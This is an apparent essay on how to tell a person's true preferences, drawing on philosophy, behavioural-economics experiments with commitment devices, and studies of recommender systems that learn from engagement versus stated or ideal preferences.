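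This objection matters because the prestige that politics brings could explain the mathematician's change of heart without being his motive, just as reproduction explains why people feel sexual desire even when they don't want children. We could test this by changing his circumstances. If he would leave politics for equally useful work that nobody would ever hear about, status doesn't govern him in the way Dai's model describes. If his concern for the poor always fades when people stop praising him for it, the model fits him rather well. Even then, we would only have learned how his mind works. As another reader told Dai, people can extract whichever preferences they like from such an agent, and there may be no objectively right way to do it.

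### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Frankfurt, Watson and Alexander all give authority to what a person thinks about her desires. Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* suggests that this can be a mistake. Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that slaves are property, and his conscience torments him for helping to steal from a woman who never did him any harm. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask whether his companion is white or black, he can't do it and says that Jim is white. Then he despises himself for his weakness. Later he writes a letter to tell Jim's owner where Jim is, but he says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell," and tears it up.

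In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described the case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which Huck fortunately acts on his sympathy. Huck fails to live up to his principles even though he never works out that they are wrong. Bennett contrasted him with the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who also felt sympathy that conflicted with his principles but thought it admirable to follow the principles. Bennett concluded that people should be willing to check their principles against their feelings, though not that they should always follow their feelings.

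Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher, gave Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argued that he can't betray Jim because during their time on the raft he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, not just because he is squeamish. Huck never puts this view of Jim into words, and he responds to a good reason without recognising it as one. If Arpaly is right, a person's conduct can show a better understanding of what matters than their stated judgement does.

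Huck's case is awkward for both Frankfurt and Watson. If Huck wishes his sense of duty had moved him, then on Frankfurt's account he is an unwilling friend, just as the addict is an unwilling addict, and his kindness is a force that isn't his own. Watson could reply that Huck's guilt is just a product of his upbringing, like the aversion to divorce. But the woman in that example sees no justification for staying married, whereas Huck thinks the case against helping Jim is overwhelming and can't think of any argument for it. So on Watson's account, Huck's values favour the slave owner unless calm and honest thought would change his mind.

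The example shows that a professed ideal can be much worse than the conduct that violates it. It may not show that the kind Huck is the real one. Suppose another boy sincerely believes slavery is wicked and has promised to hide a fugitive. His neighbour claims to own the man. The boy is fond of the neighbour, can't bear to see him ruined, and gives the fugitive up. Afterwards he is ashamed. Affection has defeated principle, as it did in Huck's case, but hardly anyone would conclude that the boy's choice revealed his true self.

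### Whose values does the true self have?

Psychologists have found that people do judge in this uneven way. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked participants to read about other people and say what reflected those people's true selves. Participants were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Those who disagreed about what was good also disagreed about the true self.

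One of the experiments separated beliefs from feelings. Some participants read about Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong and teaches people how to resist same-sex attraction, but is himself attracted to men. Others read about a Mark who is a secular humanist and sees nothing wrong with homosexuality, but the thought of same-sex couples gives him a negative feeling, which he tries to resist. People tended to find Mark's true self on whichever side they agreed with, rather than always in his beliefs or always in his feelings. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see it in the Christian's attraction to men, but not because they thought feelings were always more authentic.

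These are quick judgements about strangers in short stories, and they don't prove that nobody has a true self. Perhaps most people are decent underneath, in which case looking for the good in them would often give the right answer. But that can't explain why liberals and conservatives disagreed about Mark. They read the same facts about him, so the difference must have come from the readers.

We should therefore be suspicious when a helper claims to know what someone truly wants and it matches what he would have wanted for her. The habit of reading our own values into other people may partly explain Alexander's sympathy for the person who wants to study and Caplan's lack of sympathy for the repentant drunk. It may also partly explain why many readers are confident that the real Huck is the one who lied to the men with guns.

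Economists and policymakers have tried to replace such impressions with rules. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend gentle government efforts to steer people's choices, say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Špecián (2019), in *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences*, points out that this requires a way to tell which of people's judgements count. He examines a proposal by Hunt Allcott and Sunstein to rely on choices people make actively, with good information and after considering what matters. If people are prone to impulsive choices, the proposal puts their long-term choices first.

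Špecián finds these rules vague, because people can be more or less informed, and it isn't obvious how informed they must be before their choices count. Information can also change what a person enjoys. Wine tastes different to an expert, so her ranking of the bottles may be of little use to an ordinary drinker. Preferring long-term choices to impulsive ones is itself a value judgement. And when people say what they want in the long run, they may be giving the answer that others approve of. Caplan makes this last complaint about the drunk, and it applies to any method that asks people about their better selves.

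Whether the drinker would take the secret pill is still a matter of fact, and so is whether, at noon, sober and rested, he thinks whiskey is worth what he gives up for it. We could be wrong about either, and watching him for long enough might correct us. But when we call one of his desires the true one, we are also judging that it should count for more when it conflicts with the others, and no further observation of him will show that it should.

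The verdict can still be reasonable. If the drinker would take the pill, stands by sobriety when he is calm, and has gone to meetings for three years, the Frankfurt, Watson and button tests all indicate that he prefers sobriety. Someone who still insisted that he really wants to drink would be saying little more than that he does drink. The word "true" causes trouble mainly when the facts support different answers, as they do for Dai's mathematician, the reader who fears being cured of procrastination, and Huck.

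Watson would object that this treats a person's values too much from the outside. The drinker can't regard his own standpoint as one candidate among several, because it is the only one from which he can decide whether to pour the bottle away. That gives him a good reason to act on his values, and it gives his verdict a weight that an observer's lacks, but it doesn't make his verdict right. Huck also judged from the only standpoint he had, and a friend who helped him live by it would have helped him send the letter.

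## When people can bind or correct themselves, which side do they take?

The drinker can act on his verdict himself. At noon he could give his sister his bank card and ask her to keep it until morning. Choices like this are useful evidence because they are conduct, which the Cynic trusts, but they serve the ideal. If his regret were only talk, he would have no reason to pay for something that makes drinking harder, especially if nobody would ever find out.

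No field experiment is completely private, because someone has to offer the commitment device and record what people do with it. But researchers can design a device that gives people little or nothing beyond the restriction.

### Locking up money

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that barred withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount she had set herself. Although the account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, 202 people (28 per cent) opened it, and most of them also paid a small fee for a locked money box to which only the bank had the key. Nearly half of the 202 were saving for a celebration, such as Christmas or the local fiesta, when families are expected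 to feed a crowd.

After a year, average savings in the group offered the account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, or roughly 81 per cent of clients' initial savings. That average includes everyone who turned the account down. Savings also varied widely among those who accepted, and half the accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos.

Some of the effect may have come from the bank's sales visit. A third group got the same visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of the account. People offered the account were about six percentage points more likely than this group to have increased their savings, but the difference in average savings could have been due to chance.

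The best evidence that self-control had something to do with opening the account comes from the survey. The researchers asked clients whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, and then asked the same question about six and seven months from now. Some people would wait the extra month only if both dates were far away. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the answers made little difference among men. If women had opened accounts just to please the visitor, there is no obvious reason their answers about waiting would have predicted who opened one.

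But a woman might also lock up her savings to keep them from her husband. Ashraf and colleagues found that single women were, if anything, more likely than married women to open an account. This is weak evidence against this explanation, since single women in the region usually live with relatives who may also ask for money. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, the offer led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend 1,457 pesos more on things like sewing machines and kitchen appliances. Some of these women may have used the account to protect their savings from someone else's temptation to spend, rather than their own.

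Within the year, 110 accounts reached the date their owners had chosen, and in 109 cases the owner left the money in. This suggests that people didn't resent the restriction once they had lived with it, although many had only about two dollars to withdraw.

### Betting against one's own cigarettes

A deposit that a smoker loses if he smokes is harder to explain as a way of hiding money from relatives. Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested such a contract with the same bank in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, at random, an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. If the smoker then passed a urine test for nicotine, he got his money back, but if he failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it all to charity.

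Of 781 smokers who got the offer, 83 (11 per cent) signed. By the end of the six months they had put in an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes. Yet 66 per cent failed to quit.

The offer still raised the share of smokers who passed the test after six months by about three percentage points compared with the control group. In a surprise test after a year, when nobody had money at stake, the difference was between 3.4 and 5.7 points, depending on what the researchers assumed about the people they couldn't test. Only about 9 to 15 per cent of the control group passed, and the difference is an average over everyone who got the offer, including the nine in ten who refused it.

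The smokers who signed and failed are hard for the Cynic to explain. A man who knows he would rather smoke can get sympathy by saying he means to quit, without putting up any money, so he has no reason to hand over a week's wages that he will then lose. He may have been overconfident about quitting, but that still means he was trying to quit.

The Cynic can reply that these smokers had an audience. Some got a weekly visit from a bank employee who collected deposits, while others had to go to the bank. In the first two rounds of the experiment, the visits were offered at random. About 22 per cent of smokers signed when the contract came with visits, compared with 4 per cent when it didn't. Perhaps they liked the convenience, or wanted someone to see them trying. J-PAL, a research centre that summarises experiments on poverty, says nobody knows how much of the effect on smoking came from the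 money and how much from the contact with collectors.

### Why so few people sign

Caplan, who expected stickK to attract few customers, would give more weight to the refusals than to the signatures. About 72 per cent of the smokers who got the offer said they wanted to quit at some point in their lives, and 18 per cent said they wanted to quit now. The published averages imply that only about one in six of those who wanted to quit now signed the contract, though they could have opened it with a dollar. Karlan, who helped run both Philippine experiments, was president of stickK by the time the smoking results came out.

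Alexander replies in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* that the same part of the mind decides about the whiskey and the contract. This explanation is incomplete, because people usually consider such contracts when the temptation is weak. The drinker could sign at noon. If we say that his craving also controls his decision at noon, no choice he makes could ever count in favour of the Cynic.

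The economist David Laibson offers a better reply in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015). In theory, people who give extra weight to immediate pleasure or discomfort should want to restrict their later choices, yet few do. In his model, demand for commitment depends on how much the value of a person's time varies from day to day, how much she loses by putting a task off, how far she underestimates her own bias, and what the commitment costs to set up.

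An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an evening at the gym is worth 10 to a woman in later health. On an ordinary evening the actual burden of the effort is 6, so she would gain 4 by going. But when it is time to go, the burden feels twice as large, and she stays at home because 12 is more than 10. On a bad evening, when she has a sick child or a deadline, the actual burden is 30, and she would lose 20 by going.

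She can sign a contract that forces her to go every time. If one evening in five is bad, it is worth

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8

per evening, so she should refuse it. She has a genuine problem with self-control, she knows all about it, and the contract would still make her worse off.

If only one evening in ten is bad, the contract is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6, so she should sign. But suppose she wrongly believes that she would go on half of the ordinary evenings without a contract. She then expects to gain 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 by not signing. Since this is more than 1.6, she refuses again, but because she is mistaken and not because she is pretending.

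When Laibson chose realistic values for his model, the drawbacks of commitment often outweighed the benefits people expected from it. He concluded that demand for commitment is a special case. Caplan therefore can't infer insincerity from a refusal to commit, because sincere people with weak self-control would often refuse such contracts too. Laibson's result doesn't show that the Philippine smokers who refused were sincere, however.

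A lighter penalty would let the woman skip the bad evenings, but it might not get her out of the house on the others. The economist Anett John found signs of this problem in a later savings trial with 913 people in the Philippines. Clients who accepted her product promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. The product raised average savings considerably, but 55 per cent of those who took it defaulted and lost money. John suspects that many had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, 27 per cent of people accepted this product, while 42 per cent accepted an account that only restricted withdrawals.

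*Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) suggests that people who don't foresee their own weakness may still join organisations that restrict them, because the members seem to do well. A drinker could go to Alcoholics Anonymous because it helped his brother, without admitting that he can't control his own drinking. He would not show up in a count of people who sign contracts to restrain themselves.

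### A cheap limit on the phone

If people refuse to bind themselves because of the expense or inconvenience, more of them should agree when the device is cheap and easy to adjust. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. The participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen 60 per cent could also use it to set daily time limits. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most participants who reached a limit couldn't override it immediately.

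Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits into the last weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, people with the feature spent 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) less on the six apps than people without it. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. Unlike the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok, they were restricting only themselves.

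The researchers also offered some participants money to use the apps less for three weeks. While the payments lasted, those participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the first three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the next three. This suggests that using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow. The researchers combined these results in a model and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would spend 48 minutes a day less on the apps, or 31 per cent. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and the volunteers were not typical Americans. But if it is even roughly right, anyone who treats every minute of use as a sign of what people want is counting many minutes that those people would have chosen in advance not to spend.

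In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same trial, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems affected people very differently, adding less than ten minutes to daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They also warn that overuse doesn't make the apps harmful on balance. A person can watch more videos than she meant to and still be glad that YouTube exists.

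### Did they mean it?

A high take-up rate brings a different problem, since people may accept commitment devices they have no use for. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues offered more than 1,200 gym members some contracts that paid them only if they went to the gym often enough, and others that paid them only if they stayed away often enough. Many people took the first kind. About half of them also took the second, though hardly anyone has a self-control problem that makes them exercise both too little and too much.

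Some of these people were probably confused or choosing carelessly, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The contracts did get people to exercise more. But people who took them were not much more likely to show signs of weak self-control, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of such problems.

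Similarly, the published averages from the smoking trial imply that about 12 of the 83 smokers who signed had not said that they ever wanted to quit. In the phone trial, about 42 per cent of participants had expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones. If the people with access to limits were typical, at least a fifth of them were content with their phone use and still kept limits that constrained them. Perhaps they wanted more time on some apps and less on others, or wanted to please the researchers.

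Allcott and colleagues argue that their results are more reliable than a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, because their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, and because people who used the limits also tended to say that they wanted to cut down and to report more symptoms of addiction. But somebody eager to please the researchers would do all of these things too, so this evidence is less reassuring than it sounds.

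Third, the researchers measured demand for self-control by asking people to choose between a bonus for using the apps less and a fixed payment equal to what they expected to earn from the bonus. Somebody happy with her habits should take the fixed payment, since she gets the same money and can use her phone as she likes. But 24 per cent valued the bonus more and said this was because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

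The trial still didn't test what people would do if left alone, because the surveys first asked them how much they would ideally use each app and then encouraged them to set limits to match. The researchers expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The 78 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would bind themselves without help, but the encouragement isn't a reason to dismiss the 22 minutes a day. Politeness might lead someone to set a limit in a survey, but it is less likely to make her put up with blocked apps for three months when she could permanently opt out, as about 4 per cent did.

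Some people want to change enough to give up money or freedom to make themselves do it. We can't say how many, because the share who accept a commitment device depends so much on its cost and how it is offered. We also can't judge whether someone is sincere from one signature or one refusal. Patterns are more informative, such as a smoker who keeps making deposits when he could stop, or a phone user who accepts less money in exchange for an incentive to use the phone less.

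A commitment also binds a person to whatever she believes when she makes it, even if that belief is mistaken. If Huckleberry Finn had posted his letter turning Jim in before his sympathy for Jim could stop him, he would have committed himself to the wrong side.

### Changing the choice or changing the rule

The smoker who signs a contract takes a side before the temptation arrives. People can also take a side afterwards, when they notice that they have broken a rule they accept. The statistician Leonard Savage described doing this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), after considering two questions devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Each question offers a choice between two 100-ticket lotteries, A or B in the first and C or D in the second.

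| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred D to C, and preferred A to B because A would make him rich for certain. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. According to Savage's own theory, tickets on which two lotteries pay the same shouldn't affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. He decided that his preference for D had been a mistake and switched to C.

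Allais thought Savage's axiom was mistaken. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students written arguments for and against it, and most of those who had broken the axiom kept breaking it.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked participants whether they wanted their choices to follow various general rules, including Savage's and the one that forbids circular choices. The answers could affect their pay, because the computer might apply a rule on their behalf. Participants then chose between lotteries. If someone had broken a rule she had endorsed, the researchers showed her the conflict and let her change her choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

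Most participants endorsed the standard rules, and far fewer endorsed the contrary rules included as a check. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, many changed the choices to fit the rule, and fewer dropped the rule. By their own account, the first choices of those who changed them were a poor guide to what they wanted. Others kept their choices despite having endorsed the rule, and a few decided that they had been wrong about the rule.

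Caplan's suspicion has little force here. Nobody wins sympathy or admiration by endorsing a rule about lottery tickets, so the participants had little reason to profess one they didn't accept. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people can regard a principle as having authority over their own choices. The participants may have wanted to look consistent to the researchers, but they could also have done that by dropping the rule.

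The lottery evidence is much weaker for moral ideals. Changing a lottery choice takes a moment and requires no sacrifice, whereas the environmentalist would have to give up her car. The participants also had no craving to resist. And people may believe that experts know the right answer about rules of consistency, as they do about arithmetic, but most people don't think about eating meat or giving to charity that way.

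Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) make the general claim in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that people are fairly good at defining rational rules but rather bad at following them. This is believable about lotteries but harder to accept about morality, where people have sincerely endorsed terrible rules and sometimes behaved better than those rules required.

### Do ethicists behave any better?

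If moral ideals affect what people do, we might expect to see the effect in people who think about them for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked for the professors' opinions on matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, and then asked what the professors did themselves. For some questions, they could also check the professors' conduct directly.

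The ethicists had stricter opinions on some issues. For example, 60 per cent of them said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other fields. But 37 per cent of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors in other fields. These differences could be due to chance. The ethicists did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any issue.

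This seems to support Hanson, who compares conscious thought to a company's press office. The ethicists have spent years refining the views they profess, yet their conduct has changed little. But ethicists who thought voting was important were more likely to vote, and this link was stronger among them than in the other groups. For charity, the link between opinion and conduct was weaker among ethicists than in the other groups.

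Schwitzgebel has since suggested that most people aim to be about as morally good as the people around them, rather than good by absolute standards. If so, an ethicist may sincerely conclude that eating beef is wrong, notice that nearly all her colleagues eat it, and keep eating it herself. She never resolved to avoid everything she considers wrong, so she needn't be fighting a craving. Unlike the drinker, who says that he wants to stop, she has said only that she ought to.

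The survey also can't show what the same people would have done without their ideals. People who choose to study ethics may differ from other professors in ways that hide an effect. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) avoided this problem in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* by assigning 1,332 university students to a 50-minute discussion on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student also read one philosophical article and could watch a short video.

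In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among those who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others.

Receipts are better evidence than a professor's memory of what they ate at dinner, and an effect of seven percentage points is large for one class. The argument may not have caused the whole effect, since a video about farms can put people off their food without changing their principles. But the effect is hard to reconcile with the view that moral discussion changes only what people say.

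A commitment device could help distinguish the professors who are content to be average from those who are failing at something they want. Suppose a university offered a dining card that can't be used to buy meat and can't be changed until the end of term. A professor who condemns eating meat but does it anyway, and who takes the card, is in much the same position as the people who set limits on their phones. One who turns it down may just want to keep the option of eating meat at a dinner with guests. If she also turns down a card that lets her make an exception once a week, she probably thinks eating meat is wrong and doesn't much want to stop.

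## What happens when an AI learns from choices, and when it learns from statements?

The professor can take her time over the dining card, but the software that picks her videos, songs and news records what she does, often within seconds, and offers her more of whatever held her attention. In effect, its developers apply Samuelson's proposal to millions of people.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that learns from its users' choices to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or he may hope somebody will move the bowl. If he had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without worrying. But the host can see what is in the bowl, while a platform with millions of videos often can't tell which ones may tempt people to watch more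 than they want to.

### One more video

Kleinberg and colleagues model this problem by dividing each user into two parts. The impulsive part, system 1, reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective part, system 2, decides whether to open the app and wants to leave at a sensible time.

Suppose a woman opens a video app. While she still wants to watch, each video is worth *v* to her reflective part, and she could have spent the time on something else worth *W*. After each video there is a probability *q* that she wants another, so on average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her reflective part, but she may not manage to leave. With probability *p* a video appeals to her impulsive part, and she goes straight on to the next one without thinking. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted videos on average, and each one costs her *W*. Kleinberg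 and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average, then:

videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to her reflective part = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Let *v* be 3, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.8. She wants five videos and gains 2 from each, or 10 in all. The platform then tries out increasingly moreish videos:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Unwanted videos | Videos watched | Net value |
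|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

If the platform goes by viewing figures, it will settle on the feed that keeps her watching for 15 videos and leaves her no better off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change. If *p* rises further, to 0.92, opening the app would leave her 1.5 worse off on average, so she stops opening it, and the platform sees its keenest user suddenly quit.

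The platform in the model aims only to make her happy, but it assumes that people who watch for longer are happier, which is only sometimes true. If she wanted 15 videos instead of five, and could stop whenever she liked, she would watch 15 and gain 30, but her average visit would be the same length as when she wants five.

Moreish content isn't always bad for her either. Funnier videos may be harder to leave but also worth more. If *p* rises from 0 to 0.5 and *v* rises from 3 to 3.4, her gain grows from 10 to 11. A feed can also waste her time without being moreish. If she has to sit through ten padded videos about mending a tap, each worth 1.5, she spends twice as long as she would on five good ones and gains 5 instead of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues show that viewing time is a fair guide to a user's interests when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

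A few survey questions could help the platform interpret its viewing figures. When *p* is 0.9, the woman watches 14 videos, but if asked how many she had wanted to watch, she would say about five. From the gap of about nine, the platform could estimate how strongly its videos tempt people to keep watching and decide how far to trust viewing time. But closing the gap shouldn't be its only goal, because the gap is also zero for a person who never opens the app.

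Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that their model treats the reflective part's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann think no observer can avoid. Someone who enjoyed the last nine videos might deny that they were worth nothing. The model also assumes that a user foresees her binges well enough to stay away when the app isn't worth it. If she underestimates them, she will keep opening the app even when it isn't worth it, and the platform will never see her quit.

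### Teaching a feed by skipping

A user who understands how a feed learns can try to train it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worthwhile. In his example, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs hold her attention longer and distract her. Her reflective part decides whether to play what the service offers, and her impulsive part decides how long she listens. The service is designed to maximize her listening time, and at first it has no information about whether she has come for calm music or for the singer.

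If enough other users would also skip the singer, the service offers calm music from the start and she doesn't have to do anything. If most users want the singer, it offers him first. She can then show that she wants calm music only by skipping him, even though she would partly enjoy listening. In the model, one skip is enough, because nobody who came for the singer would skip him.

Say that calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. By skipping him she loses 8 now and gains 2 on every later recommendation, so she needs four later recommendations to break even. Counting the one she skipped, she has to look at least five recommendations ahead. Shirali's general formula for this horizon is

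*r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)),

where *r*(*a*) is the value of the tempting option and *r*(*b*) the value of the better one. Here that is 10/(10 − 8) = 5. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look ten recommendations ahead, and if he were worth only 5, two would do. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead plays the singer every time. She loses a little on each recommendation, and the service goes on offering him.

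Shirali shows that a small button for expressing disinterest would make this easier, even if clicking it were a nuisance. Suppose a click lowers her payoff by 1, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. She can click and still play him almost half the time. (If she played him more often than that, the service would do better to keep recommending him, even if her preference were clear.) Her immediate loss falls from 8 to about 5, with 4 from the songs she skips and 1 from the click. She recovers this loss after two and a half later recommendations instead of four, so her horizon shrinks from 5 to 3.5.

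These results describe a simplified world with two kinds of music, in which users know what each is worth to them and the service knows how each type of user behaves. Real services have far more to learn, and one skipped song could mean many things. But in the model, the user has to act against her immediate interest to be understood, much as the smoker did when he put up a deposit, and viewing figures leave out this burden. She also makes her choices harder to interpret. She skips the singer because she is working, so a service that concluded she disliked him would misjudge what she wants to hear in the evenings.

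### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Experiments can test whether real feeds differ much from what users say they want. In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, audited the algorithm that February with 806 American users. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then read all the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

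The comparison with followed accounts matters because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets whatever the algorithm does. Compared with that baseline, the ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much the answers normally vary.) Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but when the tweets were political, they liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18.

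Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But survey participants favoured that feed only slightly overall, and their answers went against it for political tweets. The case against learning from engagement is therefore much stronger for political tweets than for tweets in general. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. They also judged tweets one at a time and could not scroll past them as they could on Twitter.

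Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each participant said she most wanted, out of the twenty or so she had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less abuse of the reader's own side. Abuse of the other side stayed about the same.

This result should trouble anyone who expects statements to express people's better selves. A quick "yes" or "no" to a tweet is a statement, but it may be far from a reflective preference. The result also counts slightly against the Cynic's view. If participants had answered mainly to look fair-minded, we would expect them to reject abuse of their opponents as well. Perhaps more civil tweets from the other side would have done better, but the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose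 from, and half of those had already been selected for engagement.

A newer audit found a similar gap and a possible reason for it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. They asked participants about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. Participants tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly negatively correlated with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats. For Republicans it was close to zero, and in a second study the promoted values slightly matched their own.

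People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values. People often reply to a post to argue with it. X has reportedly given predicted replies up to 27 times as much weight as predicted likes, so it may have been treating arguments as requests for more such posts. This explanation is plausible but rests on very little data. Only 149 participants produced any usable engagement, and the published percentages imply that they wrote about 65 replies in total.

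### An article for one's better self

If an engagement feed can push people away from what they say they want, developers could try to build one that moves them toward it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, did this with news articles. They asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then used the answers to train one program to predict actual wants and another to predict ideal ones.

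In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants went through 42 of the articles and said whether they would like to read each one now or save it for later. The researchers then recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each participant, chosen by a program that predicted her actual wants, by a program that predicted her ideal wants, or at random. The two programs would have picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom the picks differed. For example, the program that predicted actual wants was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the one that predicted ideal wants was more likely to recommend personal finance advice.

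When the recommended article matched their actual wants, 52 per cent of people chose to read it, compared with 40 per cent when it matched their ideal wants. Everyone then had to read the article, whatever they had chosen. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the article matched to their actual wants more (4.0 against 3.5), but gave it lower ratings for making them better off (3.2 against 3.9) and for being time well spent (3.9 against 4.3). People who got the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about a fifth more for such a service.

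The ideal recommendations did better on what people said but worse on the one real choice in the experiment, whether to read the article. A sceptic could therefore doubt what people said. Nobody had to pay for the service, the researchers didn't check whether anyone's finances improved, and somebody who has just read about pensions may feel that she ought to call it time well spent. But people who only wanted to look good could also have claimed to enjoy the worthy articles, and they didn't. They seem to have distinguished having fun from being better off, and to have answered both questions fairly candidly.

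The two programs also used the same evidence, which was what each new participant did with the 42 articles, and differed only in what they tried to predict from it. An AI can therefore learn from a person's choices and still aim at her ideals, provided somebody has asked enough other people about theirs. When people argue about whether an AI should trust words or deeds, they overlook that a developer chooses the system's evidence and its goal separately.

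### More data about the wrong thing

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that platforms have the wrong aim. She uses "functional misalignment" to mean a systematic mismatch between what platforms' systems do well, predicting behaviour, and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. A recommender could predict perfectly what will hold a person's attention, show it to them, and still leave them worse off.

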